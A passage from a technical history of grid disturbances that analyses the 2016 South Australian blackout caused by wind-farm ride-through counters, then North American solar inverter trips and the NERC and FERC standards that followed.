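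The wind farms rode through the first three dips. After the fourth, at 16:18:08, most turbines at five wind farms stopped, and their combined output fell from about 226 MW to 80 MW, then more slowly to about 40 MW. The sixth dip stopped three more wind farms and temporarily cut the output of a fourth, Mt Millar, to almost nothing. In total, nine wind farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Other wind farms reduced their output by a further 42 MW for a few hundred milliseconds, which is normal during ride-through.

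Generators in the other states made up the difference through Heywood, but an alternating-current link can carry only so much. The power it transfers depends on the angle δ between the voltages at its two ends:

P = (V₁ × V₂ / X) × sin δ

V₁ and V₂ are the two voltages, and X is the reactance of the path between them, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Power transfer rises with the angle up to 90 degrees and then falls. Past that point, South Australia received less power from Victoria as its rotors fell further behind Victoria's, so they fell behind faster. Frequencies on the two sides began to diverge at about 16:18:15.2, as voltage fell throughout South Australia.

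Relays at the South Australian end detected this loss of synchronism from the ratio of voltage to current, the same quantity that falsely indicated a fault to distance relays in Ohio in 2003. In this case the relays worked as intended, separating the two systems before the swings could damage equipment or spread. The flow had reached about 890 MW when the voltage began to collapse. That was well within what the two circuits could carry for 15 minutes without overheating, so a higher thermal rating would not have helped.

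The relays opened the Heywood interconnector at 16:18:15.8, about 0.7 seconds after the last group of wind farms stopped. Two gas units near it tripped on high voltage 0.2 seconds later. The other three, at Torrens Island in Adelaide, disconnected about half a second after the separation, when frequency fell below 47 Hz. Operators had no time to intervene between the sixth dip and the blackout.

### The counter in the turbines

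When voltage at a wind turbine falls below 80 to 90 per cent of normal, depending on the model, its controller switches to a ride-through mode. One type of turbine used in South Australia could withstand a dip to 5 per cent of normal voltage for 300 milliseconds. AEMO found that every individual dip on 28 September was within the turbines' limits.

The controllers at eight of the nine wind farms also counted how often they had entered this mode. When the count reached a preset number within a set period, the controller stopped the turbine, even if the latest dip was no worse than earlier ones. The ninth farm, Mt Millar, had no such counter. Its inverters stopped supplying current about 40 milliseconds after voltage fell below 0.8 per unit, and the farm then restored its output at only about 8 MW per second.

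| Wind farms | Setting on the day | Outcome | Setting by March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Hallett farms and Clements Gap | Stop at the third dip in 2 minutes | Most turbines stopped after 16:18:08 | Ride through at least 6 in 2 minutes |
| Hornsdale and the two Snowtown farms | Stop at the sixth dip in 30 minutes | Almost all stopped after the sixth dip | Ride through 20 in 2 hours |
| Mt Millar | No count | Fell to almost zero | Changes under study |
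| Waterloo | Ride through 10 in 30 minutes | Rode through all six | Unchanged |

Wind farms in the far south-east, such as Canunda and Lake Bonney, also stayed connected. They tested the setting less severely because the voltage dips there were shallow and their turbines entered ride-through mode at most once.

The number of voltage dips each wind farm counted depended on its turbines' threshold as well as on the weather. The Hallett turbines entered ride-through mode only when voltage fell below 80 per cent of normal, so they did not count the first dip and stopped at the fourth, the third they had counted. Hornsdale and Snowtown counted all six. Without the recloser's failed attempt, they would have counted five, which their settings allowed. Neither the recloser nor the turbine controllers had malfunctioned.

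Manufacturers had practical reasons for the limit. During a dip, the grid cannot accept the turbine's full output, but the wind keeps driving the blades. Many modern turbines turn the surplus into heat in resistors, which then need time to cool. Each dip also jolts the drive train and tower. In *Australian Energy Regulator v Pacific Hydro Clements Gap Pty Ltd*, one of the later court cases, Justice White (2021) noted that the limit also benefits the grid, because a turbine that breaks down unexpectedly can endanger supply.

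The limits, however, seem to have included a generous margin. Owners and manufacturers told AEMO that they could raise them somewhat without harming the equipment. AEMO had accepted new settings for Snowtown and Clements Gap by 10 October, less than two weeks after the blackout, but the Hallett farms took until late December.

AEMO did not know about the counters because its checks on wind farms were unlikely to reveal them. Before a wind farm connected, AEMO simulated its response to severe faults, using a model that the owner supplied. None of the models for the affected farms included the counter. Deliberately short-circuiting a transmission line to test a wind farm is risky and therefore rare, so after a farm connected, AEMO relied mainly on recordings of ordinary faults, which usually come one at a time. AEMO had no record of a wind farm failing after repeated dips, in Australia or abroad.

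Some owners knew no more than AEMO did. Suzlon, a turbine manufacturer, had designed the counter at the Hallett farms and chosen its settings. In *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL HP 1 Pty Ltd*, Justice Besanko (2022) recorded as an agreed fact that the owners, subsidiaries of the energy company AGL, learned of the counter only after the blackout. Neither the national rules nor the farms' performance standards specified how many voltage dips a wind farm had to withstand.

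This was a common-mode trip. The turbines' protection counted voltage dips, so turbines with the same setting and a similar history of dips stopped together. A simulation of any single fault, however severe, would have shown them staying connected. Some data-centre power supplies use similar counting logic. The loss of the Heywood interconnector, by contrast, was a cascade, because it resulted from the loss of wind generation.

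### Why load shedding came too late

South Australia had lost the interconnector before and had kept some customers supplied each time. In AEMO's records, three earlier separations also began with a large loss of generation inside the state, but at Northern, a coal-fired power station. The last column of the table below gives the RoCoF calculated from the peak flow on Heywood.

| Date | Generation lost | Stored energy | Peak flow on Heywood | Calculated RoCoF |
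|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 520 MW | 10,693 MW·s | 950 MW | 2.2 Hz/s |
| 8 March 2004 | 480 MW | 7,617 MW·s | 825 MW | 2.7 Hz/s |
| 14 March 2005 | 465 MW | 11,127 MW·s | 900 MW | 2.0 Hz/s |
| 28 September 2016 | 456 MW | 3,000 MW·s | 890 MW | 7.4 Hz/s |

The initial losses and the peak flows were similar in all four cases. The main difference in 2016 was that the grid had less stored energy, because wind farms and imports had replaced most of the synchronous generators.

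AEMO put the shortage in 2016 a little higher, at 966 MW. This was the sum of the 510 MW that Heywood had been importing before the wind farms cut out and the 456 MW they then lost. The formula gives

RoCoF = 966 × 50 / (2 × 3,000) ≈ 8 Hz per second

AEMO reported about 6 Hz per second. The formula's result may differ because it counts only the energy stored in the gas units, though customers' motors also store some, and because relays may already have disconnected some load. The separation also caused sudden jumps in voltage angle, which AEMO cautioned may have distorted the frequency readings.

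Either figure was too high for the load-shedding scheme. Its first stage began at 49 Hz and its last at 47.5 Hz, and each took 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to measure the frequency and open the breakers. At 6 Hz per second, frequency falls from 49 to 47.5 Hz in 0.25 seconds, so the last stage would have finished at least 0.4 seconds after frequency passed 49 Hz. Frequency would already have reached 47 Hz, where generators may disconnect, after 0.33 seconds. At 3 Hz per second, the fall from 49 to 47 Hz takes 0.67 seconds, or longer if the earlier stages slow it. AEMO's simulations showed that the scheme would very probably work at up to 3 Hz per second and very probably fail above 4.

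More inertia might not have prevented the blackout. If the scheme had disconnected 60 per cent of demand in time, about 800 MW of demand would have remained, possibly more than the surviving generators could supply. AEMO also tested a much faster scheme that acted after the separation, and found that shedding so much load so quickly could push voltage high enough to trip generators. It concluded that the blackout was inevitable once the Heywood interconnector had opened. Shedding load before then offered a better chance of preventing it.

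### Wind, settings, weather or preparation

The blackout quickly set off an argument about renewable energy. According to RenewEconomy's trade-press article *Regulator says AEMO made errors, but not to blame*, conservatives and the federal Coalition blamed "intermittent" renewables. AEMO's final report, published in March 2017, gave some basis for two different headlines. SBS's *South Australia blackout* said the operator had found wind farms to blame, while InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) put the wind farms' part down to "a technicality".

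Intermittency in the usual sense, meaning output that varies with the wind, explains little of what happened. Of the 456 MW, AEMO attributed only about 35 MW to turbines shutting down because the wind was too strong. Wind output had fallen more sharply at about 15:40, which pushed the flow on Heywood about 160 MW above its secure limit, but AEMO's dispatch system brought the flow back within the limit in 15 minutes or less. AEMO said the effect of high wind was greater than it had expected, and recommended better forecasting.

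Wind power mattered more because it had displaced synchronous generators. If more of them had been running, the state would have had more inertia, and load shedding would have been more likely to prevent the blackout after the separation. AEMO accepted that the changing mix of generation contributed to the outcome. This is a criticism of how the grid was prepared for wind power, and it would also apply on a calm day if imports were high and few synchronous generators were running.

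The best evidence that the settings were a decisive cause is a simulation by AEMO. AEMO removed the three lines that failed before the blackout, and then a fourth that failed afterwards, but let the wind farms keep running. South Australia stayed connected to Victoria, even when AEMO added a sudden loss of 200 MW from high winds. The result is more credible because AEMO had first corrected its models against recordings of the real event, after finding that the older versions misjudged how fast wind farms recovered. However, AEMO could not rule out that the storm would have caused a blackout later in some other way.

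Without the storm damage, there would have been no voltage dips to count. If the simulation is right, however, losing the lines would not have blacked out the state on its own. The lines were not designed for tornado winds, and the weather forecasts had not included tornadoes.

Critics also asked why AEMO had not prepared for a storm it knew was coming. At 08:30 it assessed the risk using a forecast of gusts up to 120 km/h and took no special precautions. From 12:57 the forecast was for gusts up to 140 km/h, but AEMO did not revisit its decision. It later argued that under its existing practice the new forecast would not have changed that decision, because the network owner, ElectraNet, had not warned that its lines were vulnerable. AEMO also simulated the event as if it had prepared for the simultaneous loss of six lines, and found that the blackout would still have happened.

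AEMO was assessing its own conduct, so an outside view was important. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) checked the conduct of all parties against 50 rules and reported in December 2018 that AEMO had breached five clauses, mostly on how it reassessed risks and notified companies. The AER concluded that these breaches had not contributed to the blackout, which it attributed ultimately to extreme weather, and took no enforcement action. In *AER investigation report into South Australia's 2016 state-wide blackout* (2018), AEMO responded that no operational action it could have taken would have prevented the blackout, and that the regulator had confirmed this.

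The regulator said only that the breaches were not a cause and that AEMO had met its core obligations. Those obligations may still have been too weak. Importing less power, for example, would have left more room on the interconnector, but AEMO had no reason under its rules to order this, partly because it did not know about the counters.

### The court cases

In August 2019 the Australian Energy Regulator sued four wind farm operators. It alleged that they had failed to ride through disturbances as their performance standards required, and that these failures had contributed to the blackout. Every case ended in a settlement that the Federal Court approved.

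Snowtown 2 paid A$1 million in penalties, Clements Gap's owner Pacific Hydro paid A$1.1 million, and three AGL companies paid A$3.5 million. Hornsdale also settled, and together with Pacific Hydro it paid slightly more than A$1.6 million, according to pv magazine Australia's *Pacific Hydro and Hornsdale to pay over $1.6 million in penalties*.

The companies admitted only that they had run their turbines with settings that neither AEMO nor ElectraNet had approved in writing. The regulator dropped its claim of causation against Pacific Hydro and AGL. In *Australian Energy Regulator v Snowtown Wind Farm Stage 2 Pty Ltd*, Justice White (2020) noted that 34 of the 37 turbines then in service had shut down after the sixth dip, but that the company did not admit that its breach had caused the shutdown.

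The judgments therefore leave AEMO's simulation untested. A regulator may drop a claim because it is wrong, because it is hard to prove or because the defendant will settle without it, and the judgments do not show which reason applied. They also leave some doubt about what the old rules required. White described the Snowtown setting as below the required standard, but the parties in the AGL case agreed that the rules specified no explicit number of dips.

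The courts treated the failure to disclose the setting as serious in itself. When AEMO decides how much power an interconnector can safely carry, it has to assume that each generator meets its agreed standards. Besanko accepted that the missing information had compromised AEMO's ability to keep the system secure, even though AGL's failure was inadvertent and AGL had not profited from it.

### What changed, and the later separations

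As a first precaution, AEMO treated the suspect wind farms as a single generator that might fail at any moment, and from 3 October 2016 it limited their combined output accordingly. It lifted the restriction on each farm once the owner had raised the farm's ride-through limit. It also required at least three large synchronous units to run at all times.

The state government added a direct limit on RoCoF. Imports over Heywood now had to be low enough that losing the interconnector would not make frequency change faster than 3 Hz per second. With the 3,000 MW·s available on the day of the blackout, the formula gives a maximum of

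3 × 2 × 3,000 / 50 = 360 MW

which is about 150 MW less than Heywood had been carrying. This limit restricted imports about 15 per cent of the time between October 2016 and early March 2017.

The new turbine settings were tested on 3 March 2017, when three severe faults struck the South Australian grid within two seconds. All the Hallett-type wind farms then running stayed connected, and AEMO thought it likely that some or all of their turbines would have stopped under the old settings. Some risk remained, because AEMO had not confirmed the limits at three other wind farms, and ElectraNet had recorded 11 faults in one half-hour, one more than several farms could ride through.

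The regulator's proposals went to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the national rules. In its own review, completed in December 2019, the AEMC concluded that the rules dealt well with the loss of a particular line or generator but poorly with conditions, such as a widespread storm, that might disable an unpredictable combination of them. It called these "indistinct events" and in 2022 changed the rules to let AEMO take precautions against them. In 2018 it had also added repeated dips to the technical standards for new generators. AER reported that, by the time of its review, AEMO and others had carried out all but one of its own recommendations, and AEMO was to consider the last in its response to the AEMC.

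New equipment gradually replaced some of the emergency restrictions. A 100 MW battery next to the Hornsdale wind farm began operating in December 2017. In the same month ElectraNet introduced a scheme that detects a sudden surge on Heywood, signals batteries to discharge and then sheds load if necessary, before the two sides lose synchronism. In 2021 ElectraNet completed four synchronous condensers, rotating machines like generators but without a turbine to drive them. They supply short-circuit strength, and their flywheels store about 4,400 MW·s, more than the five gas units had in 2016. AEMO could then reduce the usual minimum number of large gas units from four to two. In 2022 the Hornsdale battery, by then 150 MW, began to imitate the inertia of a rotating machine.

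South Australia has separated from the other states several times since then without another statewide blackout. On 25 August 2018 lightning cut off Queensland, and the resulting swing in power also opened the Heywood interconnector. Relays shed load in New South Wales and Victoria but not in South Australia. In November 2019 a false signal in protection equipment isolated the state for about five hours, and from 31 January 2020 storm damage to towers in Victoria isolated it for more than two weeks.

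These events were easier than the one in 2016 in one important respect, because South Australia was exporting power all three times it separated, which left it with a surplus and made its frequency rise. The controls had to reduce generation quickly, whereas in 2016 they would have had to replace hundreds of megawatts of supply, or shed that much load, within a fraction of a second. The long separations show that the state can run on its own for days. It did so again for a week in November 2022, after a storm brought down a transmission tower near Tailem Bend. During that week AEMO had to order cuts in rooftop solar output to keep supply from exceeding what the state could use.

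## North American solar trips and the rules that followed, 2016 to 2026

Six weeks before the South Australian blackout, solar plants in California cut their output after a short circuit that relays had cleared in 42 milliseconds. As in Australia, planning models had not predicted the response. The western North American grid was large enough to absorb the lost generation, but similar losses followed in California, Texas and Utah. NERC and US federal regulators spent much of the next decade turning advice about inverter settings into binding rules.

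### The Blue Cut fire and a false frequency reading

On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in the Cajon Pass, north-east of Los Angeles, spread towards five high-voltage lines. It caused 15 faults that day, and after four of them solar plants reduced their output. The largest drop came at 11:45, when two phases of a 500,000-volt line short-circuited. Solar output fell by 1,178 MW, although no plant had lost its connection to the grid, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

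About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters whose phase-locked loops had measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz. About 450 MW more went into momentary cessation, and about 100 MW tripped because of excess current on the direct-current side, for reasons manufacturers had not yet established. These rounded estimates add up to slightly more than the measured total.

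The false reading came from the kind of sudden jump in voltage angle described earlier. Suppose that a controller measures frequency by timing one complete cycle. At 60 Hz, a cycle of 360 degrees takes 16.67 milliseconds. If the voltage jumps back by 20 degrees during the cycle, the wave has to cover 380 degrees before the cycle is complete. The measured cycle is then 5.6 per cent longer:

T = 16.67 × 380 / 360 ≈ 17.59 milliseconds

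f = 1 / 0.01759 ≈ 56.8 Hz

A forward jump of the same size shortens the cycle and gives 63.5 Hz. This example only illustrates the principle. The voltage recorded on 16 August was also distorted, and a phase-locked loop tracks the angle continuously instead of timing whole cycles.

The inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or below. To drop from 60 to 57 Hz in that time, the grid's actual frequency would have to fall by 300 Hz per second, about 50 times the rate AEMO reported in South Australia. Measuring frequency over a longer period would therefore have reduced protection very little. With the same 20-degree jump, a measurement averaged over ten cycles gives a reading of 59.7 Hz.

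NERC's own standard, PRC-024-2, had encouraged the instantaneous trip. It set voltage and frequency ranges within which a generator's protection must not disconnect it. Outside those ranges, a generator could trip but did not have to. However, the table for the western grid listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz, so many manufacturers concluded that their inverters had to trip at once.

Certification also favored quick disconnection. Solar developers are not utilities, so the US electrical code required them to install inverters certified to a product standard called UL 1741. Its tests drew heavily on IEEE 1547, a standard for small generators on local networks, where engineers had long wanted generators to disconnect quickly. A developer could therefore need a certificate based on rules that conflicted with those the plant had to follow.

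Manufacturers confirmed the cause by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters. One model measured a frequency very close to its 57 Hz limit. Its manufacturer agreed with CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, to delay low-frequency trips by five seconds and high-frequency trips by two seconds. A false reading passes within a few cycles, long before either delay ends.

Once CAISO and the local utility, Southern California Edison, knew what to look for, they found more cases. By May 2017 they had counted eleven such losses since the previous August, ranging from 30 to 1,178 MW. The true figures may have been higher, because the control-room system recorded values only about every four seconds.

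Momentary cessation was potentially the greater danger, because most installed inverters did it by design. In simulations for NERC, a single fault lowered voltage below 0.9 per unit at about 7,200 MW of inverters. The western grid is planned to withstand the sudden loss of two units at the Palo Verde nuclear station in Arizona, which together produce well under half that amount. NERC first advised that inverters restore their output within five seconds, but it shortened the limit after later simulations showed that delays longer than half a second could threaten stability over a wide area.

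### What the first fix uncovered

The false frequency readings were easy to fix. In June 2017 NERC issued an alert that owners had to answer. Their replies showed that more than 6,200 MW of solar plants, 37 per cent of the inverter capacity reported, had the same weakness. All the affected inverters came from one manufacturer, which by early October had changed the setting on over 97 per cent of its transmission-connected solar inverters in CAISO's area.

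On 9 October 2017, the Canyon 2 Fire caused two faults east of Los Angeles within about two minutes. NERC and WECC, which oversees reliability in the western grid, reported in *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) that no inverter tripped on frequency. Solar output still fell for other reasons, by 682 MW after the first fault and 937 MW after the second.

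The table lists the main events through 2023. The losses are for solar plants on the transmission system and exclude other generators.

| Event | Solar output lost | Where plants were affected | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cut Fire, 16 August 2016 | 1,178 MW | Widely across southern California | False low frequency, momentary cessation |
| Canyon 2 Fire, 9 October 2017 | 682 MW, then 937 MW | Much of Southern California Edison's area | Overvoltage trips, momentary cessation |
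| Angeles Forest, 20 April 2018 | 877 MW | Southern and central California | Momentary cessation, overvoltage and reverse-current trips |
| Palmdale Roost, 11 May 2018 | 711 MW | Southern and central California | Momentary cessation, overvoltage and reverse-current trips |
| San Fernando, 7 July 2020 | 205 MW, then 1,000 MW | Four utilities' areas in California | Momentary cessation, slow recovery, overcurrent trips |
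| Odessa, 9 May 2021 | 1,112 MW | Up to 200 miles (320 km) from the fault | Phase-locked-loop and overvoltage trips, momentary cessation |
| Odessa, 4 June 2022 | 1,711 MW | Mainly West Texas | Overcurrent, phase-jump and overvoltage trips |
| Southwest Utah, 10 April 2023 | 921 MW | South-west Utah | Overvoltage, phase-locked-loop and overcurrent trips |

Like the trips caused by false frequency readings, the overvoltage trips in 2017 happened because inverters acted on too brief a measurement. At one plant, voltage exceeded 1.4 times its normal peak for about one millisecond. The limits in PRC-024-2 were meant for root-mean-square voltage, a type of average over time, but some inverters applied them to individual samples. Tripping could not protect the equipment from the spike, because a circuit breaker takes two or three cycles to open, so surge arresters are used for that purpose.

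Some voltage spikes caused a second kind of trip. An inverter normally keeps the voltage on its direct-current side high enough for power to flow from the panels to the grid. If the grid-side voltage briefly rises above that level, current flows backwards through diodes in the inverter and into the panels. In one manufacturer's inverters, this triggered a major fault that a technician had to reset. The affected inverters stayed off for an average of 81 minutes in 2017 and until the next day in 2018. Manufacturers told NERC and WECC that reverse current did not damage the inverters, and panels can tolerate at least their rated current in reverse.

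The 2017 investigation found that voltages at the inverters were much higher than at the plants' connections to the grid, but it could not fully explain why. A disturbance near Odessa, West Texas, in May 2021 provided part of the answer. A surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station, and relays cleared the resulting fault in three cycles. Only one of the solar plants had detailed recordings from inverters that had tripped. Those recordings showed that the inverters had raised the voltage themselves, according to *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a joint report by NERC and Texas RE, the body that oversees reliability in Texas.

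The inverters were programmed to supply reactive current in proportion to the fall in voltage, which helps during a fault, but they kept supplying it briefly after the fault had cleared. As an illustration, suppose voltage falls to 0.7 per unit and an inverter supplies two units of reactive current for each unit of missing voltage. It then injects 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 per unit. On a weak connection with a short-circuit ratio of 2, that current raises voltage by roughly 0.6 / 2, or 0.3 per unit. When normal voltage returns, the leftover current pushes the total to about 1.3 per unit, the level at which these inverters tripped. Only this trip limit is an actual figure from the inverters. The manufacturer had fixed it in the inverter, and the plant's owner could not change it.

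At another Odessa plant, the inverters stopped injecting current during the fault, waited 100 milliseconds and then resumed. They followed the plant controller's last instruction from before the fault, which was to supply reactive power. Voltage was already high by then, so they should have been absorbing reactive power. The extra reactive power pushed voltage past the limit of the relays on the plant's internal circuits, and the whole plant disconnected.

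A plant controller also delayed recovery at Odessa, as several had in the Canyon 2 Fire. Grid operators limit how quickly a plant may change its output, so that other power stations have time to adjust. A plant controller normally applies this limit, but it suspends its commands while voltage is low. When voltage recovers, the controller resumes its commands and may apply the limit to an inverter that is still returning to full power. The limit is then counterproductive, because it holds back power that the grid needs. By 2018 one California plant had removed this conflict, and it recovered visibly faster than in earlier events.

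At Odessa, the largest cause was loss of synchronism in the phase-locked loop, which accounted for 389 MW at two plants. Their inverters were set to shut down when the voltage angle shifted by about 10 degrees, half the jump in the worked example above. One of these plants was farther from the fault than any other affected plant. The manufacturer had decided that other protection was sufficient and was shipping new inverters with this trip disabled. It would remove the trip from existing plants only on request.

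The owner of one of these two plants was updating its inverters between the May event and a second Texas fault on 26 June 2021. During the June fault, the plant tripped on overcurrent instead. NERC and Texas RE therefore questioned whether disabling one protection would be enough, since another might then trip the inverter. The second protection may never have operated before because the first tripped the inverter sooner.

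Synchronous generators also lost output in some of these events. After the Angeles Forest fault, a 125 MW gas turbine tripped because its fuel-gas pressure fell while its controls were reducing output, and the associated steam turbine lost 75 MW over the next 19 minutes. The gas-fired station where the 2021 Odessa fault occurred lost 192 MW, partly because relays correctly disconnected the faulty unit. In the 2022 event, synchronous generators lost 844 MW and solar plants lost 1,711 MW, for a total of 2,555 MW. The Texas grid operator plans for a sudden loss of 2,750 MW, so the grid had little margin left.

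### Common settings or interacting controls

These were mostly common-mode trips, in which plants responded to the same fault rather than to each other's trips. Frequency never fell low enough for the loss of one plant to trip another. In both the Canyon 2 Fire and the 2021 Odessa event, it reached its lowest point 3.3 seconds after the fault, at 59.88 and 59.81 Hz respectively. Voltage around Odessa returned to near normal within a couple of cycles of the fault clearing. The high voltages that tripped many inverters arose inside the plants and were largely absent at their connections to the grid.

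The similarities among the plants are clearest in the Utah event. NERC and WECC's *2023 Southwest Utah Disturbance* (2023) reports that nine solar plants lost 921 MW of output. Seven of them, which together lost 681 MW, had inverters from the same manufacturer, TMEIC. Four of those seven had entered service between July and September 2016 and recorded both overvoltage and phase-locked-loop trips in 2023; together they lost 520 MW.

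The evidence about interactions over short distances is weaker. Neighbouring plants can change one another's voltage within a cycle, and most of the Utah plants had no high-speed recordings. The test after the Blue Cut fire does not rule out such interactions either. It showed that an inverter would trip when exposed to the recorded voltage, but other plants may already have affected that voltage.

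At Odessa, some inverters also continued to affect voltage after they stopped supplying current, because their output capacitors stayed connected. At one plant, the reactive power supply rose from 9 to 16 Mvar when all the inverters tripped, though voltage at the plant's grid connection rose only slightly. On a weaker network with more such plants, the same behaviour could help start a cascade.

In a few places, controls responded to one another's effects. After the Palmdale Roost fault, a direct-current link between southern California and the Pacific Northwest temporarily stopped transferring power because voltage at its southern end was too low. Power moved to other lines, whose voltage fell, and an automatic scheme in the north-west switched equipment to support the voltage. All of this worked as designed, but NERC and WECC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource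 Interruption Disturbances Report* (2019) says that planners had probably not studied these actions sufficiently in combination with momentary cessation at solar plants.

A slower interaction appeared about six minutes after the 2021 Odessa fault. Frequency had recovered and risen slightly above normal, to 60.028 Hz, which was 0.011 Hz above the range in which plants need not respond. Under a typical 5 per cent setting, a plant changes its output by its full rating when frequency changes by 5 per cent, or 3 Hz. The correct response was therefore

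0.011 / 3 ≈ 0.37 per cent

or 0.37 MW for a 100 MW plant. Some plants cut their output far more than that. An overreaction of this kind can disturb the very frequency that the plants are meant to control, although in this case it did not cause another large loss.

These events differ from a cascade such as the North American blackout of 2003 because most of the damage came from many inverters responding separately to one fault. Changing a setting the inverters shared could prevent part of it. Conflicts between controllers inside individual plants were harder to fix, because the combination could fail even when each controller worked as programmed.

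### Why the models missed it

Before a plant connects, engineers simulate how it will respond to faults. The usual method represents the three phases of the grid as a single balanced wave and advances in steps of about a quarter of a cycle. The method is efficient for studying how thousands of generators swing against one another over several seconds, but it misses a one-millisecond voltage spike. Most models of this type also leave out the phase-locked loop.

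NERC and Texas RE listed nine causes of trips at solar plants and found that conventional simulations could accurately represent only one, the trip on a sudden phase jump. Electromagnetic transient models, which calculate the voltage and current waves in much finer detail, could represent eight. They could not represent trips by a low-frequency relay on a plant's internal circuits, because they contained few detailed relays.

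ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, had required electromagnetic transient models from new inverter plants since 2016, and it had such models for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants it reviewed. Many predated its stricter quality rules, and it had never tested them properly. The models appeared to lack important protections and hard-coded responses. A detailed model that omits the relevant trip gives the same false reassurance as a simple one, as AEMO had found with the wind farms in South Australia.

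In some cases even the owner did not know the settings. At one Utah plant, the owner's list of protections differed from the manufacturer's record of those it had left in place, and neither party could say which was correct. At a second plant, someone had disabled the low- and high-voltage ride-through functions in all but two inverters. Nearly all of the plant's inverters tripped, while those two stayed connected and went into momentary cessation. Simulations could not have reliably predicted these responses until someone checked the equipment.

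Net demand in CAISO's area rose by about 130 MW immediately after the Angeles Forest fault and by 100 MW after Palmdale Roost. Investigators attributed the increases mainly to customers drawing more power from the grid after small solar systems on local networks stopped producing. They could not measure those systems directly, so the figures are estimates.

### From guidelines to mandatory standards

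NERC first relied mainly on alerts and guidance. An alert in May 2018 asked owners to eliminate momentary cessation where their equipment allowed and to shorten it elsewhere. Guidelines that followed in 2018 and 2019 recommended, among other things, that inverters keep supplying current during faults and not trip when a phase-locked loop briefly loses synchronism. NERC could require owners to answer an alert but not to follow a guideline.

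NERC and WECC's *San Fernando Disturbance* (2020) concluded that outreach had helped but was not effective enough on its own. Some plants had newer inverters that could have met the guidelines, but nobody had changed the inverters' settings. After Odessa, most of the owners and operators involved knew about the guidelines but were not following them. Owners planned no corrective action at most plants, and several said their plants had "operated as designed".

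In the second half of 2021, ERCOT kept finding smaller solar losses in Texas, of roughly 100 MW or more. Plant owners cooperated but often did not know about the problems until someone asked, according to Texas RE (2022). A NERC and WECC report on four more disturbances in California repeated the Odessa recommendations, according to the trade publication Daily Energy Insider.

PRC-024, the binding standard, had two large gaps. It covered voltage and frequency protection but not trips caused by overcurrent, reverse current or a phase-locked loop that had lost synchronism. It also regulated settings instead of results, so an owner could pass an audit by documenting acceptable settings even if the plant had tripped during an ordinary fault. Some owners set their inverters to trip exactly at the standard's limits, although the equipment could have tolerated more. A revision, PRC-024-3, clarified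 how to measure voltage but left most of these problems unresolved.

IEEE 2800, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, was much broader. It set technical requirements for inverter plants on the transmission system, including that they ride through phase jumps of up to 25 degrees. A plant that met this requirement would tolerate the 20-degree jump in the worked example. But an IEEE standard is binding only when a regulator or grid company adopts it, or when a contract includes it.

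The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission system, made the change compulsory. Its Order 901, issued in October 2023, directed NERC to write standards for inverter-based resources on performance, data sharing, model validation, and planning and operating studies. The order spread the filing deadlines over November 2024, 2025 and 2026, and required all the standards to be in force before 2030. The first group included three that address the failures described here:

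| Standard | What it requires | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-028 | Recording equipment at inverter plants | Investigators often lacked the data to explain a trip |
| PRC-029 | Actual ride-through within set ranges of voltage and frequency | The old standard regulated only certain protection settings |
| PRC-030 | Analysis and correction of unexpected changes in output | Owners often learned of a failure only from investigators |

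NERC had begun work on the second and third standards before FERC's order, and its investigators cited the Utah event as further evidence that both were needed. FERC approved all three standards in 2025. NERC also extended its register of owners, because its standards had not covered many smaller plants, whose owners may never have received the earlier alerts. By May 2026 the register was due to include owners of inverter plants of at least 20 megavolt-amperes connected at 60,000 volts or more.

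In May 2025, while these standards were still coming into effect, NERC issued an alert on inverter performance and modelling at the highest of its three levels, which required recipients to report on a list of essential actions. NERC has since begun to develop separate requirements for data centres, which can disconnect together in a similar way.

### The dispute over older plants

The strongest objections concerned equipment already installed. After the Blue Cut fire, one manufacturer said that about 40 per cent of its inverters in service would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. A software change was not always enough, given the hardware limits described earlier, and some manufacturers had closed. In other cases, engineers might have to rebuild dismantled test laboratories. If a replacement inverter used a different direct-current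 voltage, the owner might also have to rearrange the solar panels.

Owners could also argue that they had followed their contracts. California's standard connection agreement for inverter plants expressly allowed the plants to stop supplying current during a fault, as long as they stayed connected. An owner who had bought equipment under that agreement had reason to resist paying for a different design a few years later. Even willing owners could face delays. One California plant had improved its recovery from momentary cessation by 2018 but was still waiting for its planning authority's approval to eliminate the practice.

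NERC accepted that some equipment had real limits, but its survey after the 2018 alert suggested that these affected only part of the fleet. Owners reported on more than 13,500 MW of solar plants, of which about 9,700 MW used momentary cessation. They said they could eliminate it at about 5,200 MW. Of the 4,500 MW where they could not, about 2,500 MW entered momentary cessation only when voltage fell to 0.4 per unit or less, which happens over a much smaller area than a dip below 0.9. The other 2,000 MW or so, 15 per cent of the capacity surveyed, had a more sensitive threshold.

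The survey relied on owners' reports and covered only one kind of behaviour, so it does not show that every other trip was cheap to fix. The 1.3 per unit overvoltage limit at Odessa, for example, was also built into the equipment, though better tuning of the plant's controls might have kept voltage below it. But the survey undermines a general objection to retrofits, because more than half of the capacity that used momentary cessation could have stopped using it without new inverters.

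Known problems also appeared in newer plants, and hardware limits do not explain why. The Utah plant with most of its ride-through functions disabled had entered service in late 2020, four years after the Blue Cut fire. When its owner asked the manufacturer for a fix, the manufacturer focused on IEEE 1547, the standard for local networks. Other manufacturers had already developed fixes for the trips that occurred in Utah but had not installed them widely. NERC and WECC argued that manufacturers should contact every affected owner instead of waiting for the next large event.

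The same conflict delayed PRC-029. Early drafts failed in industry ballots, partly because manufacturers and owners doubted that older equipment could meet the new frequency requirements. In August 2024 NERC's board used a special power for the first time to complete the standard before FERC's deadline. The final version allows exemptions for plants already in service if their owners document a hardware limit. Owners therefore don't have to replace equipment that cannot comply, but some plants will still stop during faults. Grid operators will have a record of where those plants are, which they did not have in 2016.

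### Whether performance has improved

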